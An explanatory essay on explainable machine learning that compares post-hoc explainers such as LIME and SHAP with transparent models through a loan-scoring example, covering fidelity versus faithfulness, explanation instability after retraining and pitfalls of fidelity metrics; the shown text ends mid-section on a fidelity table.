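# Post-hoc explainers and transparent models: keeping the explainer separate, and what a second opaque layer costs

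## A model, its explainer, and a model that needs none

Machine-learning models are functions that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. A lender can fit one to the records of earlier borrowers and use it to estimate whether a new applicant will repay. Hospitals, insurers and courts use models similarly. Many contain thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can follow how the numbers combine to give a particular output. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make such outputs understandable to people.

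Developers can keep a model that nobody can follow and attach an explainer, a separate procedure or model that produces explanations of it. Or they can build a model that people can read directly, which serves as its own explanation. Researchers have argued for about a decade over which is better, often using the same words for different things.

### One loan application, two arrangements

A lender might record each applicant's income, savings, debt, length of credit history, number of accounts that went bad, and recent missed payments. These facts form the input, x. The model, f, turns them into an output, f(x), which here is an estimated chance of default. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above a threshold.

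Suppose first that f is a large neural network. It passes the input through a series of layers, each computing a list of numbers from the list before it. The list that one layer computes for one applicant is called an activation. An engineer can print every activation for an applicant and still not know why the network gave her that score. The model is opaque, or in the older phrase a black box, so the lender adds an explainer. The explainer produces a post-hoc explanation, which is made after training for a model that wasn't designed to provide one. Some explainers are model-agnostic, which means they work with any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. Others, as *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) notes, work only with a particular class of model, such as neural networks.

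A common kind of explainer builds a surrogate, a simpler model g that imitates f. Its developer runs f on many inputs, records the outputs, and fits g (a short decision tree, for instance) to those outputs instead of to the real repayment records. A global surrogate imitates f for all applicants, while a local one imitates it only for applicants similar to the person in question. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, apply the same distinction to explanations in general, where a global explanation lets someone follow the whole logic of a model and a local one gives the reasons for a single decision. The applicant mostly needs a local explanation, but a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats everyone needs a global one.

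An explainer can also return a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the input that makes the model give a different output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a loan applicant who would have qualified with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings. She might also have qualified with a job that paid $500 more a week. Both statements can be true, and the lender usually cannot know which change would be easier for her. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) points out that a counterfactual is still truthful about the model's behaviour, even though a separate algorithm produces it afterwards. Anyone with access to f can feed it the changed row and see whether the decision flips, but the counterfactual does not show how f treats other applicants.

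Learned explainers are neural networks that developers train to output explanations, usually in words, and they are opaque themselves. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes an early system in which one model chose actions and a second model put the first model's strategy into words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations.

Now suppose instead that f is a rule. Rudin sketches one for lending. It refuses an applicant in any of three situations:

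- her credit history is too short and at least one account has gone bad;
- at least four accounts have gone bad;
- she has a recent missed payment and a high share of her accounts are in arrears.

The lender can tell an applicant in the last situation exactly that, and the sentence she hears is the part of the model that produced her refusal. Even if the rule had hundreds of such clauses, the lender would need to show her only one. This is a transparent model, meaning that a person can see from its own structure how it reaches its outputs. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised types. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a kind of linear model, and cites interpretability as a reason.

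A concept bottleneck can make a neural network partly transparent. This layer passes the network's prediction through named, human-readable concepts, so a reader can see that the score follows from, say, "unstable income" and "heavy existing debt". How the network gets "unstable income" from the raw data may remain as obscure as before.

Transparency is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Lipton observes that a deep enough decision tree or a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a small tree can mislead. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people shown a decision tree tended to name the feature at its top as the most important, which is not necessarily correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, recall that researchers had treated attention, the weights a language network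 puts on different words, as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on this. They would hold every model claimed to be inherently interpretable to the same tests as a post-hoc explainer.

Whether the lender loses accuracy by choosing a rule depends on the Rashomon set. This is the set of all models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one, for instance those whose error is within one percentage point of the lowest achievable. Rudin conjectures that this set is often large, and that a large set probably contains a model people can read.

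### Too complicated, or secret

A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret, and the remedies differ. Publishing a huge neural network would let outsiders see which variables it uses and study its parts, but it would remain about as hard to follow. With a secret model, outsiders may not even be able to submit test cases. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but its documentation indicates that people could follow it if the owner released it. Secrecy also gives owners a reason to make their models complicated, since outsiders can easily reconstruct a short formula from its outputs.

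In a real credit-scoring dispute, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had given the customer a poor automated rating. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, states that the customer is entitled to an explanation good enough to understand the decision and challenge it. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, f. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, it must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and an authority or court weighs any claim of business secrecy.

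Some writers cause confusion by using "transparent" to mean "disclosed". *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) calls models "not transparent" if they have a readable form but the lender hides them so that competitors cannot copy them. In the sense defined above, such a model is transparent to the lender's staff but opaque to the applicant.

### Matching the model and giving its reasons

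An explanation can agree with a model's outputs without giving the model's reasons. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. Guidotti and colleagues measure it with ordinary accuracy scores, using the model's outputs in place of the true answers. Faithfulness is whether an explanation gives the reasons the model used.

Suppose a model rejects everyone who earns under $30,000, and that among the lender's applicants, all the low earners and only the low earners live in one district. A surrogate that rejects everyone from that district matches the model's decision on every applicant, so its fidelity is perfect. But it is unfaithful, because it explains the decisions by address when the model used income.

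The difference shows when a low earner moves house, because the model still refuses her but the surrogate now accepts her. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when one language model can stand in for another, measures the two kinds of agreement separately. It compares the models' predictions, then removes parts of the input one at a time and compares how the predictions change. The paper describes it as a critical failure when one model is used to explain another and the two agree on outputs but rely on different inputs.

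Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. So neither users' approval nor their success at a task can establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for grading faithfulness instead of treating it as all or nothing, because an explanation that simplifies a model must leave something out.

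Zhong and colleagues' definition of a faithful explanation is strict but still open to argument. The explanation must include every condition of some rule in the model that the applicant met, but it may also include extra conditions. If the rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, the lender may tell a 19-year-old that it refused her for having an income below $5,000 and being 20 or younger. Zhong and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the lender could have split the rule by age and had an equivalent model. The statement does describe a group the model refuses, but she could reasonably conclude from it that her age counted against her when it made no difference.

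A faithful explanation also describes only the model. It can show that f relied on missed payments, but not whether missed payments cause default. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this point by calling the explanation a model of the model. They argue that, however accurate f is and however faithful the explanation, neither can show how the world works without outside evidence.

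### Words without settled meanings

Lipton found "interpretability" ill-defined and sorted its several meanings into transparency (how the model works) and post-hoc explanation (what else one can learn from it). The vocabulary is still unsettled. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, tabulate conflicting definitions from thirteen works. Miller equates interpretability with explainability. Molnar treats explainability as the stronger term, requiring both interpretability and additional context. For Berente and colleagues, interpretability depends on the reader, while explainability is a property of the algorithm. Jinfeng Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some writers consider interpretable models explainable by default, some hold the reverse, and others use the words interchangeably.

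"Fidelity" also varies in meaning. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it as agreement with the mechanisms a model used to reach its prediction, which is the same as faithfulness. A reader who sees a claim of "high fidelity" therefore has to check what the researchers measured.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve. The figure is rough because the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a sample of 25.

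Lipton's division causes the least trouble in practice. Under it, "transparent" and "inherently interpretable" both describe a model that people can read, and "post-hoc explanation" describes what a separate explainer produces. "Interpretable" and "explainable" are ambiguous on their own.

### The dispute, and the number of things to understand

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for separating explanations from the model because confining developers to readable models reduces flexibility, accuracy and usability. Two years later, Rudin argued that nobody should rely on explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions, because the explanations can misrepresent what the model computes. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics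 demands an exact explanation, and that a readable model may be preferable where it is equally accurate. Rudin accepts that some application might need a black box, though she had not met one. By 2026 she had co-written a paper with Moshkovitz and others in which they prefer interpretable models where feasible, but add that large language models have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

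If the lender's model is transparent, a reviewer of the system has to understand only the model. If the model has an explainer, the reviewer has to understand both, and either may be readable or opaque.

| | Readable explainer | Opaque explainer |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable model** | A large decision tree, with a simple procedure that finds the nearest branch leading to approval | A short lending rule, with a language model that turns it into letters to applicants |
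| **Opaque model** | A neural network, with a small decision tree as surrogate | A neural network, with a learned explainer |

An explainer is sometimes useful even for a transparent model, as the large tree shows. Sokol and Vogt describe how a procedure can read a counterfactual from two neighbouring branches. The counterfactual is sound because it comes from the model's own structure. Using a language model with the lending rule is safer than it looks, because a reviewer can check each letter against the rule.

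A reviewer can't check an explanation of an opaque model by reading the model itself, and so must, as Rudin puts it, "troubleshoot two models rather than one". Suppose the surrogate lists the applicant's age as the main reason for a refusal. The network may rely on age, which could be unlawful, or the surrogate may have used age as a stand-in for length of credit history. Even though the surrogate is readable, the reviewer can't tell from reading it which has happened.

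## Attaching a separate explainer and swapping either part

A model-agnostic explainer needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a developer can attach one to a finished model and, in principle, later replace either part while keeping the other. This works well for the software, but the explanations carry over less well. They can change a great deal even when the developer only retrains the same kind of model with a new random seed.

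### Fitting a surrogate around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known way to build a local surrogate. LIME explains the output for a case x in five steps.

1. Choose readable features. A text model may take in long lists of numbers that nobody can read, so the developer also describes x by a row of ones and zeros, x′. Each entry records whether some readable item is present, such as a word in a text or a patch of similar pixels in an image.
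2. Perturb the case. LIME sets a random selection of the ones to zero, which gives a variant z′, and then turns z′ back into an input z that f accepts. For an image, this means greying out some of the patches.
3. Query f with each variant and record the output, f(z).
4. Weight each variant by how close it is to x.
5. Fit g, a simple model that predicts f(z) from z′, so that the close variants count most.

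For tables of numbers such as the lender's, LIME can draw its variants from a bell curve centred on the applicant (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021, *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*). One variant might have slightly more income and another slightly less debt.

The surrogate that LIME returns is the solution to

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

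where:

- G is the set of surrogates the developer is willing to consider, for instance all linear models, and g is one of them.
- π_x(z) is the closeness of the variant z to x. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ is a width that the developer sets. The weight is 1 at x itself, about 0.37 at a distance of σ, and about 0.02 at twice that distance.
- L(f, g, π_x) is the surrogate's error near x. It adds up π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all the variants, so a mistake on a distant variant costs almost nothing.
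- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.
- argmin picks the g for which the sum is smallest, and ξ(x) is that g, the explanation.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the explanation at K words by making Ω infinite when g uses more. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME chooses the words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 variants, explaining a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees, here 1,000) took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

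An explanation can reveal a flaw that an accuracy score does not. In one test of LIME, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection.

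Ribeiro and colleagues admit two weaknesses. First, the readable features may be unable to express what the model uses. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why. Second, if f is highly nonlinear even close to x, no linear g will fit it. They suggest measuring how well g fits f on the variants and showing the user this local fidelity score.

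### A worked example

Let f multiply two inputs, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, and let the case be (1, 2), where the output is 2. Four queries are enough to fit a linear surrogate:

| Query | f |
|---|---|
| (1.1, 2.1) | 2.31 |
| (1.1, 1.9) | 2.09 |
| (0.9, 2.1) | 1.89 |
| (0.9, 1.9) | 1.71 |

All four points are equally far from (1, 2), so they get equal weight. The average output is 2.20 when x₁ is 1.1 and 1.80 when it is 0.9, a rise of 0.4 over a distance of 0.2, so the weight of x₁ is 2. The same sum for x₂ gives a weight of 1. The four outputs average 2, so the surrogate is 2 + 2(x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 2), or

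g = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2.

It misses each of the four outputs by only 0.01. Near (1, −2), the same procedure gives g = −2x₁ + x₂ + 2, so raising x₁ lowers the output there, although it raises the output near the other case. Each explanation is correct near its own case, but neither describes the whole model.

Suppose the developer replaces f with the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ − 2. The explainer runs as before and gives the same explanation at (1, 2). But the two models differ by (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 2), which grows quickly away from that point. At (3, 5), the old model returns 15 and the new one returns 9. A person who saw only the explanation at (1, 2) could not tell that the model had changed.

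In the other case, (1, −2), the old and new models both return −2, so a developer who compared their outputs on the two cases would find no difference. But the explanation at (1, −2) has changed from −2x₁ + x₂ + 2 to 2x₁ + x₂ − 2, which reverses any advice about x₁. Unchanged outputs therefore don't justify keeping the old explanations.

### Global surrogates and Shapley values

A global surrogate has to match f everywhere, so it needs no neighbourhood. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes an early example, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1996), which imitates a neural network with a decision tree. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because every split leaves fewer training examples on each side. *X-TREPAN* (2015) explains that when a branch holds fewer examples than a set minimum, TREPAN makes up the difference with extra inputs, using the network as an "oracle" to label them. Its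 splits are m-of-n tests, such as "at least two of these three: short credit history, high debt, a recent missed payment". Craven and Shavlik found that the trees matched the network well and predicted the true answers better than trees trained directly on the data. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that TREPAN handles only two-way classification. Ribeiro and colleagues object to global surrogates in general, because such surrogates are often too large to read or too simple to represent the model.

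SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides an output among the features. It borrows from game theory a rule for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. Feature i then receives

φ_i = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

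where M is the number of features and |S| is the size of S. The second bracket is what i adds to the features already known, and the first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before i. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 2), let 0 stand in for an unknown value. Knowing either input alone leaves the output at 0, and knowing both raises it to 2, so each input receives 1. LIME gave them weights of 2 and 1. The two methods disagree here because they measure different things: LIME's weights describe the effect of a small change, while SHAP's values divide up the whole output. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's rule is the only one of its additive kind with three properties. The shares add up to the output (counting a base value for when nothing is known), an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes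 more.

### Why either part can change alone

LIME, TREPAN and the general version of SHAP use f only by submitting inputs and reading outputs. If a new model accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output, the explainer's code runs unchanged. The lender's risk team can release version 7 of the model while another team is still improving version 3 of the explainer. The lender can also replace the explainer without retesting the model's accuracy, because the explainer cannot change any lending decision.

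The explainer itself can also be split into replaceable parts. In *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency*, Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) identify three in a surrogate explainer: the readable features, the sampling, and the step that fits g and reads off the explanation. For numerical tables, a developer might cut each column into quartiles or use a decision tree to choose the cuts, and then fit either a linear g or a tree. Lundberg and Lee created Kernel SHAP by keeping LIME's regression but replacing its closeness weights with weights derived from Shapley's rule, so that the regression estimated SHAP values.

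An explainer can be compatible with a model and still not suit the purpose. Sokol and colleagues warn that explainers with off-the-shelf settings may perform poorly on a given problem. Poyiadzi and colleagues compared where six surrogate methods draw their samples, and found that methods with the same stated goal extract different information from the model. LIME samples around the applicant, while a method called GSLS finds the nearest input that gets the opposite decision and samples around that. For an applicant far below the threshold, LIME describes what affects her score near her current position, while GSLS describes what matters at the point where refusal turns into approval. She probably wants the information from GSLS, but the software would not warn a developer who had used LIME instead.

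Queries also take time. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026), explaining one shipment with Kernel SHAP took 10,000 model evaluations, and explaining 100 shipments for each of six models in each of twenty training runs took 120 million. Besides f, Kernel SHAP needs a set of background rows, usually taken from the training data, to fill in values for features it treats as unknown. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing these rows changes the quantity being estimated. A lender who wants to reproduce an explanation later must therefore store the background data, the random seed, and the versions of the model and the explainer.

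Some explainers give up this independence for speed or detail. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, list the main ones that need access to the model's internals:

- Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM need gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input or in an internal layer.
- DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores backwards through a network's layers.
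- TreeExplainer reads the splits of a decision tree or a collection of trees.

*AcME* (2021) describes the tree and neural-network versions of SHAP as ways to compute the values faster by using the model's structure. The speedup can be large. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which requires no model queries. But an explainer that relies on the model's structure may not work after the model changes type. If the lender replaces a neural network with a random forest, Integrated Gradients is no longer useful, because a forest's output is a series of flat steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learned explainers depend on the specific model, so developers usually have to train a new one for each model.

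### The 2016 case for separation

In a 2016 position paper, Ribeiro and colleagues claimed five advantages for keeping the explainer separate. The most important is a free choice of model. They argue that people can take in only so much, which limits how complex a model can be if people must be able to read it. No short list of rules can accurately judge the sentiment of a sentence when the vocabulary runs to thousands of words and a "not" can reverse the meaning of any of them. Images and audio are harder still. The argument is strong for text and images, but much weaker for a table with six columns like the lender's.

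A separate explainer also allows the form of the explanation to vary by user. One user wants the evidence for a decision, another wants the evidence against it, and another wants to know what would have changed it. Users also differ in how much detail they tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case where users found 41 rules overwhelming and another where a user patiently worked through 29,050. A readable model has one form of explanation, and its developer has to choose the level of detail before training.

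The explanation can also use different features than the model does. A text model may work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, while the explanation refers to the words themselves. A rule or linear model built on embeddings would be simple in form but mean nothing to a reader.

Their other two advantages concern replacing the model. An organisation that uses a readable model trains its staff to read that kind of model, and has to retrain them when it switches to a better kind. With a separate explainer, staff keep seeing explanations in the same format. The explainer also makes it easy to compare a new model with the current one, because it can describe both in the same terms. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no machine-learning training, could use LIME's explanations to pick which of two classifiers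 would do better on new data.

They illustrate this with the sentence "This is not bad." and two sentiment classifiers. One is a logistic regression, which gives every word a fixed weight. The other is an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order, applied here to sentence embeddings. LIME explains both with the same kind of bar chart, which shows a weight for each word. For the LSTM, "not" and "bad" both have positive weights because together they produced the positive prediction.

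The example also shows a drawback of the common format. A linear surrogate can't represent a combination, so it divides the credit between the two words. A network that responded only to the pair would behave like x₁·x₂, with each input equal to 1 when its word is present, and an evenly weighted linear fit would give each word 0.5. Someone reading that chart could easily conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise. A bar chart for the logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because that model does give each word a separate weight. The two charts look alike but have to be read differently, so anyone comparing the models needs to know which chart comes from the surrogate.

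Ribeiro and colleagues concede several limits besides the legal and ethical one for exact explanations. An overall understanding of a complex model may stay out of reach, and local explanations may contradict one another, as the two surrogates for x₁·x₂ do, because a flexible model can use a feature differently depending on the others. For text, they built a partial overall picture by selecting a small set of varied, representative explanations, but they did not know how to extend the method to images or tables. Acting on an explanation is also harder with a surrogate than with a rule list, where a developer can edit a clause they dislike. A developer who dislikes a surrogate's weight can remove the feature and retrain the model, but Ribeiro and colleagues regarded richer kinds of correction as an open problem.

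### What a swap leaves to redo

Their paper calls switching the underlying model "trivial" under this arrangement. That is true of the code, but a good deal of work remains.

| What changes | Explanations | Neighbourhood | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of model, retrained | Recompute all of them, even where the output is the same | Check that the old width still fits | Repeat fidelity and faithfulness tests |
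| Different kind of model | Recompute all of them | Retune | Repeat, after checking that the explainer needs no internal access |
| New input features | Recompute all of them | Retune, and rebuild the readable features and background data | Repeat |
| Different explainer or settings | Recompute all of them | Tune for the new explainer | Repeat for the explainer; the model's accuracy tests still stand |

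When the model is swapped, it is easy to forget that the explainer's neighbourhood may need to change too. Poyiadzi and colleagues note that LIME's default width is a rule of thumb based on the number of input features, so it stays the same regardless of the model. Suppose the lender replaces a smooth network with a decision tree whose estimate changes only when income crosses $30,000. For an applicant who earns $24,000, variants within $2,000 of her income all get the same output, so the surrogate gives income a weight of zero even though it is the only feature the tree uses. A width that reaches past $30,000 makes income the main factor, although the narrower width might have worked well for the network.

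When a lender changes its model, it can recompute the explanations in its files, but it can't take back a letter it has already sent to an applicant, who may be acting on it. How much this matters depends on how much the explanations change with the model.

### How much explanations change when a model is retrained

A developer has to know how much an explanation varies when nothing has changed before attributing a different explanation to a new model. Hwang and colleagues measured this by varying the random seeds of the model and the explainer separately. In one example, a model trained on German credit records rejects an applicant with high confidence. SHAP's top three reasons are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In a second run on the same model and applicant, they are savings, checking account status and credit history. On a larger credit dataset, Give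 Me Some Credit, two runs on the same neural network produced different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons. Each run used 100 randomly chosen background rows, a common setting.

Which seed mattered more depended on the amount of data. With a few hundred records, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, while with about 45,000 the reverse was true. Hwang and colleagues could make the results more consistent across runs by condensing the background rows into clusters, but on Give Me Some Credit the top-three lists then usually differed substantially from those computed with all the background data.

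Balfaqih and Arief looked at rankings averaged over many cases, where noise of this kind should partly cancel out. They trained six models on 5,964 shipments of medical supplies to predict whether each would go by air or by land and sea. They then retrained each model twenty times, with a new seed and a new split of the data each time, and compared SHAP's lists of the five most important features. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.80 for gradient boosting (a model that adds up many small decision trees), 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for one of the neural networks. On average, two runs shared about four of the five features for the tree-based models and fewer than three for the network.

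Replacing one kind of model with another also changed the lists. The average overlap between different models' lists was 0.44, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points. Balfaqih and Arief tested whether the explainer caused the differences by replacing each model's top five features with their average values. This moved the predicted probabilities by 18.3 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. So the lists picked out features that each model relied on, and the models probably relied on different ones.

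*Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports results that look more reassuring. SHAP rankings for elite football barely changed between training seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network, where 1 means an identical order. But a correlation over the full ranking can hide changes at the top, and an applicant who receives three or four reasons for a refusal depends on that part of the list. In the shipping study, different models' full rankings had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, mainly because the models agreed on which of the 47 features hardly mattered.

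The tree-based models in the shipping study were both the most accurate and the most consistent in their top features, but *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) finds across many datasets that a more accurate method does not necessarily give more stable explanations. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their random choices. They compared explanations only where two networks of similar accuracy gave the same prediction for the same input, and the important features still differed. On tabular data, the random starting weights caused more of this variation than the order of the training examples or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The effect was weaker for images. They recommend recording each source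 of randomness separately, because a single stored seed may not be enough to reproduce a model. They also recommend training several models and reporting how often each feature appears at the top of the list.

Correlated features explain much of the instability. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either and predict equally well, and chance decides which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Suppose two equally good models exist, one relying more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. A ranking that reflects each model must put income first for one and the debt ratio first for the other, so it changes if retraining turns one model into the other. A ranking that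 stays the same must misdescribe one of them, unless it declares a tie and leaves the order incomplete. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP values and report ties where features are interchangeable, which brought the rate of reversals below 1%. This is a sensible answer for a regulator who wants to know what drives lending decisions in general. It suits the applicant less well, because a single model refused her and an average over 25 models does not give that model's reasons.

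Changing the model matters more when the explanation is a counterfactual, because people act on it. A loan applicant may spend a year paying off $5,000 of debt, and by then the lender may have retrained the model. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets and tested each one on 25 changed models for each of eight kinds of change. Retraining the network on a random resample of its data changed 4.9% of its predictions on average, while small adjustments to its fitted parameters changed 0.95%. On a breast-cancer dataset, 96% of the counterfactuals from a standard method that ignores future model changes still worked after the small adjustments, but only 50% did when the same network was retrained from a new random seed.

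Several methods are designed to produce counterfactuals that still work after the model changes, but a guarantee against one kind of model change may not extend to another. A method designed for small adjustments to the model kept 94% of its counterfactuals working under those adjustments, but only 11% when the model was retrained with a new random seed on the same dataset. The most durable method, RobX, never fell below 99.4% under any kind of model change, but its stricter setting required the largest changes to the inputs on every dataset. For the lender's applicant, more durable advice would probably mean paying off more debt.

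The advice can even stop working partly because applicants follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) considers what happens when many applicants follow the same recommendation and the lender then retrains the model on the results. For example, opening a savings account may once have been a sign of reliability, but it becomes a weaker sign when refused applicants open one because the lender told them to. The retrained model may then ignore the account, so the applicants who followed the advice gain nothing. The paper finds that this often happens with counterfactuals, because they can recommend changing things that do not themselves cause repayment.

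A lender can at least look for such shifts before it releases a new model. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) subtract the old model's feature scores from the new model's for each case and compare the difference with the change in the outputs. They tested this on 45 pairs of small models. When the two versions differed only in a cosmetic setting, such as the search method in a nearest-neighbour model, the ten most important features stayed the same. Changes to a model's structure changed the scores a lot, and the outputs often changed with them. They suggest a closer look when the scores change without a matching change in the outputs, as happens to the explanation of x₁·x₂ at (1, −2). Their numerical thresholds are only starting points, because they used three small datasets and one fixed seed. A lender would do better to retrain its current model several times with different seeds,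 measure how much the scores change each time, and investigate any update that changes them more than retraining did.

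## Measuring how often the explainer agrees with the model

A surrogate's fidelity to the model is easy to calculate but easy to misread, because it depends on which applicants the lender tests. Even when average fidelity is high, the surrogate can disagree with the model on every applicant in the group most likely to want an explanation.

### The formulas

When f and g both return labels, such as "approve" and "refuse", fidelity is the share of cases on which the labels match:

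fidelity = (1/n) × sum over i of 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of cases, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses this formula to score a three-level decision tree as a surrogate.

When the outputs are numbers, such as an estimated chance of default, a common measure is

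R² = 1 − [ sum of (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ] / [ sum of (f(xᵢ) − f̄)² ]

where f̄ is the model's average output. The top of the fraction is the surrogate's squared error, and the bottom is the error of someone who always answers with the average. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

For a local surrogate, R² weights each term in both sums by LIME's closeness weight, π_x(zᵢ), and uses a weighted average for f̄, so distant variants hardly count. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) applied this weighted R² to a version of LIME on an image network, where the surrogates explained only 21.7% of the variance in the network's outputs. LIME's chart looks the same whether the figure is 21.7% or 95%, which is a good reason to show users the score, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest.

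Papers also differ on whether higher or lower fidelity is better. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average error between surrogate and model, so a score of 0.05 would be excellent there but very poor in most other papers, where higher is better.

### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

The earlier example of f = x₁·x₂ had the surrogate g = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 near the case (1, 2). The four queries were 0.1 away from the case in each direction. If they are a distance h away instead, the best linear surrogate stays the same, but it misses each output by h². Its R² works out as

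R² = 5 / (5 + h²)

which is 0.998 when h is 0.1, 0.833 when h is 1, and 0.357 when h is 3. So the same surrogate can be nearly perfect or poor, depending on the area over which someone tests it. Adding an x₁·x₂ term would bring R² to 1 at every distance, but the surrogate would then be the model itself.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning the range of cases it describes. In the paper's toy example, a decision tree with seven leaves matched a black box on 92% of a grid that covered the whole input space. On a smaller region, a tree of the same size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could reach 92%. But if the region is too small, the explanation is useless. An applicant would learn almost nothing about what to change from a surrogate that held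 only for applicants with incomes within $50 of hers.

Poyiadzi and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions to a neural network inside circles of different sizes around one case. The first feature's weight was positive in the largest circle but negative in the smaller ones, where fidelity was higher. The weights and fidelity barely changed between the two smallest circles. They therefore suggest fitting surrogates at many sizes and looking for where the explanation stops changing much, instead of relying on one preset size.

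### A surrogate that approves everyone

Suppose f approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a surrogate always answers "approve". Its fidelity is 90%, yet it is wrong about every refusal. A second surrogate makes more mistakes overall but captures most of the refusals:

| | Always "approve" | Second surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the 900 approvals | 900 (100%) | 774 (86%) |
| Matches among the 100 refusals | 0 (0%) | 80 (80%) |
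| Overall fidelity | 90% | 85.4% |
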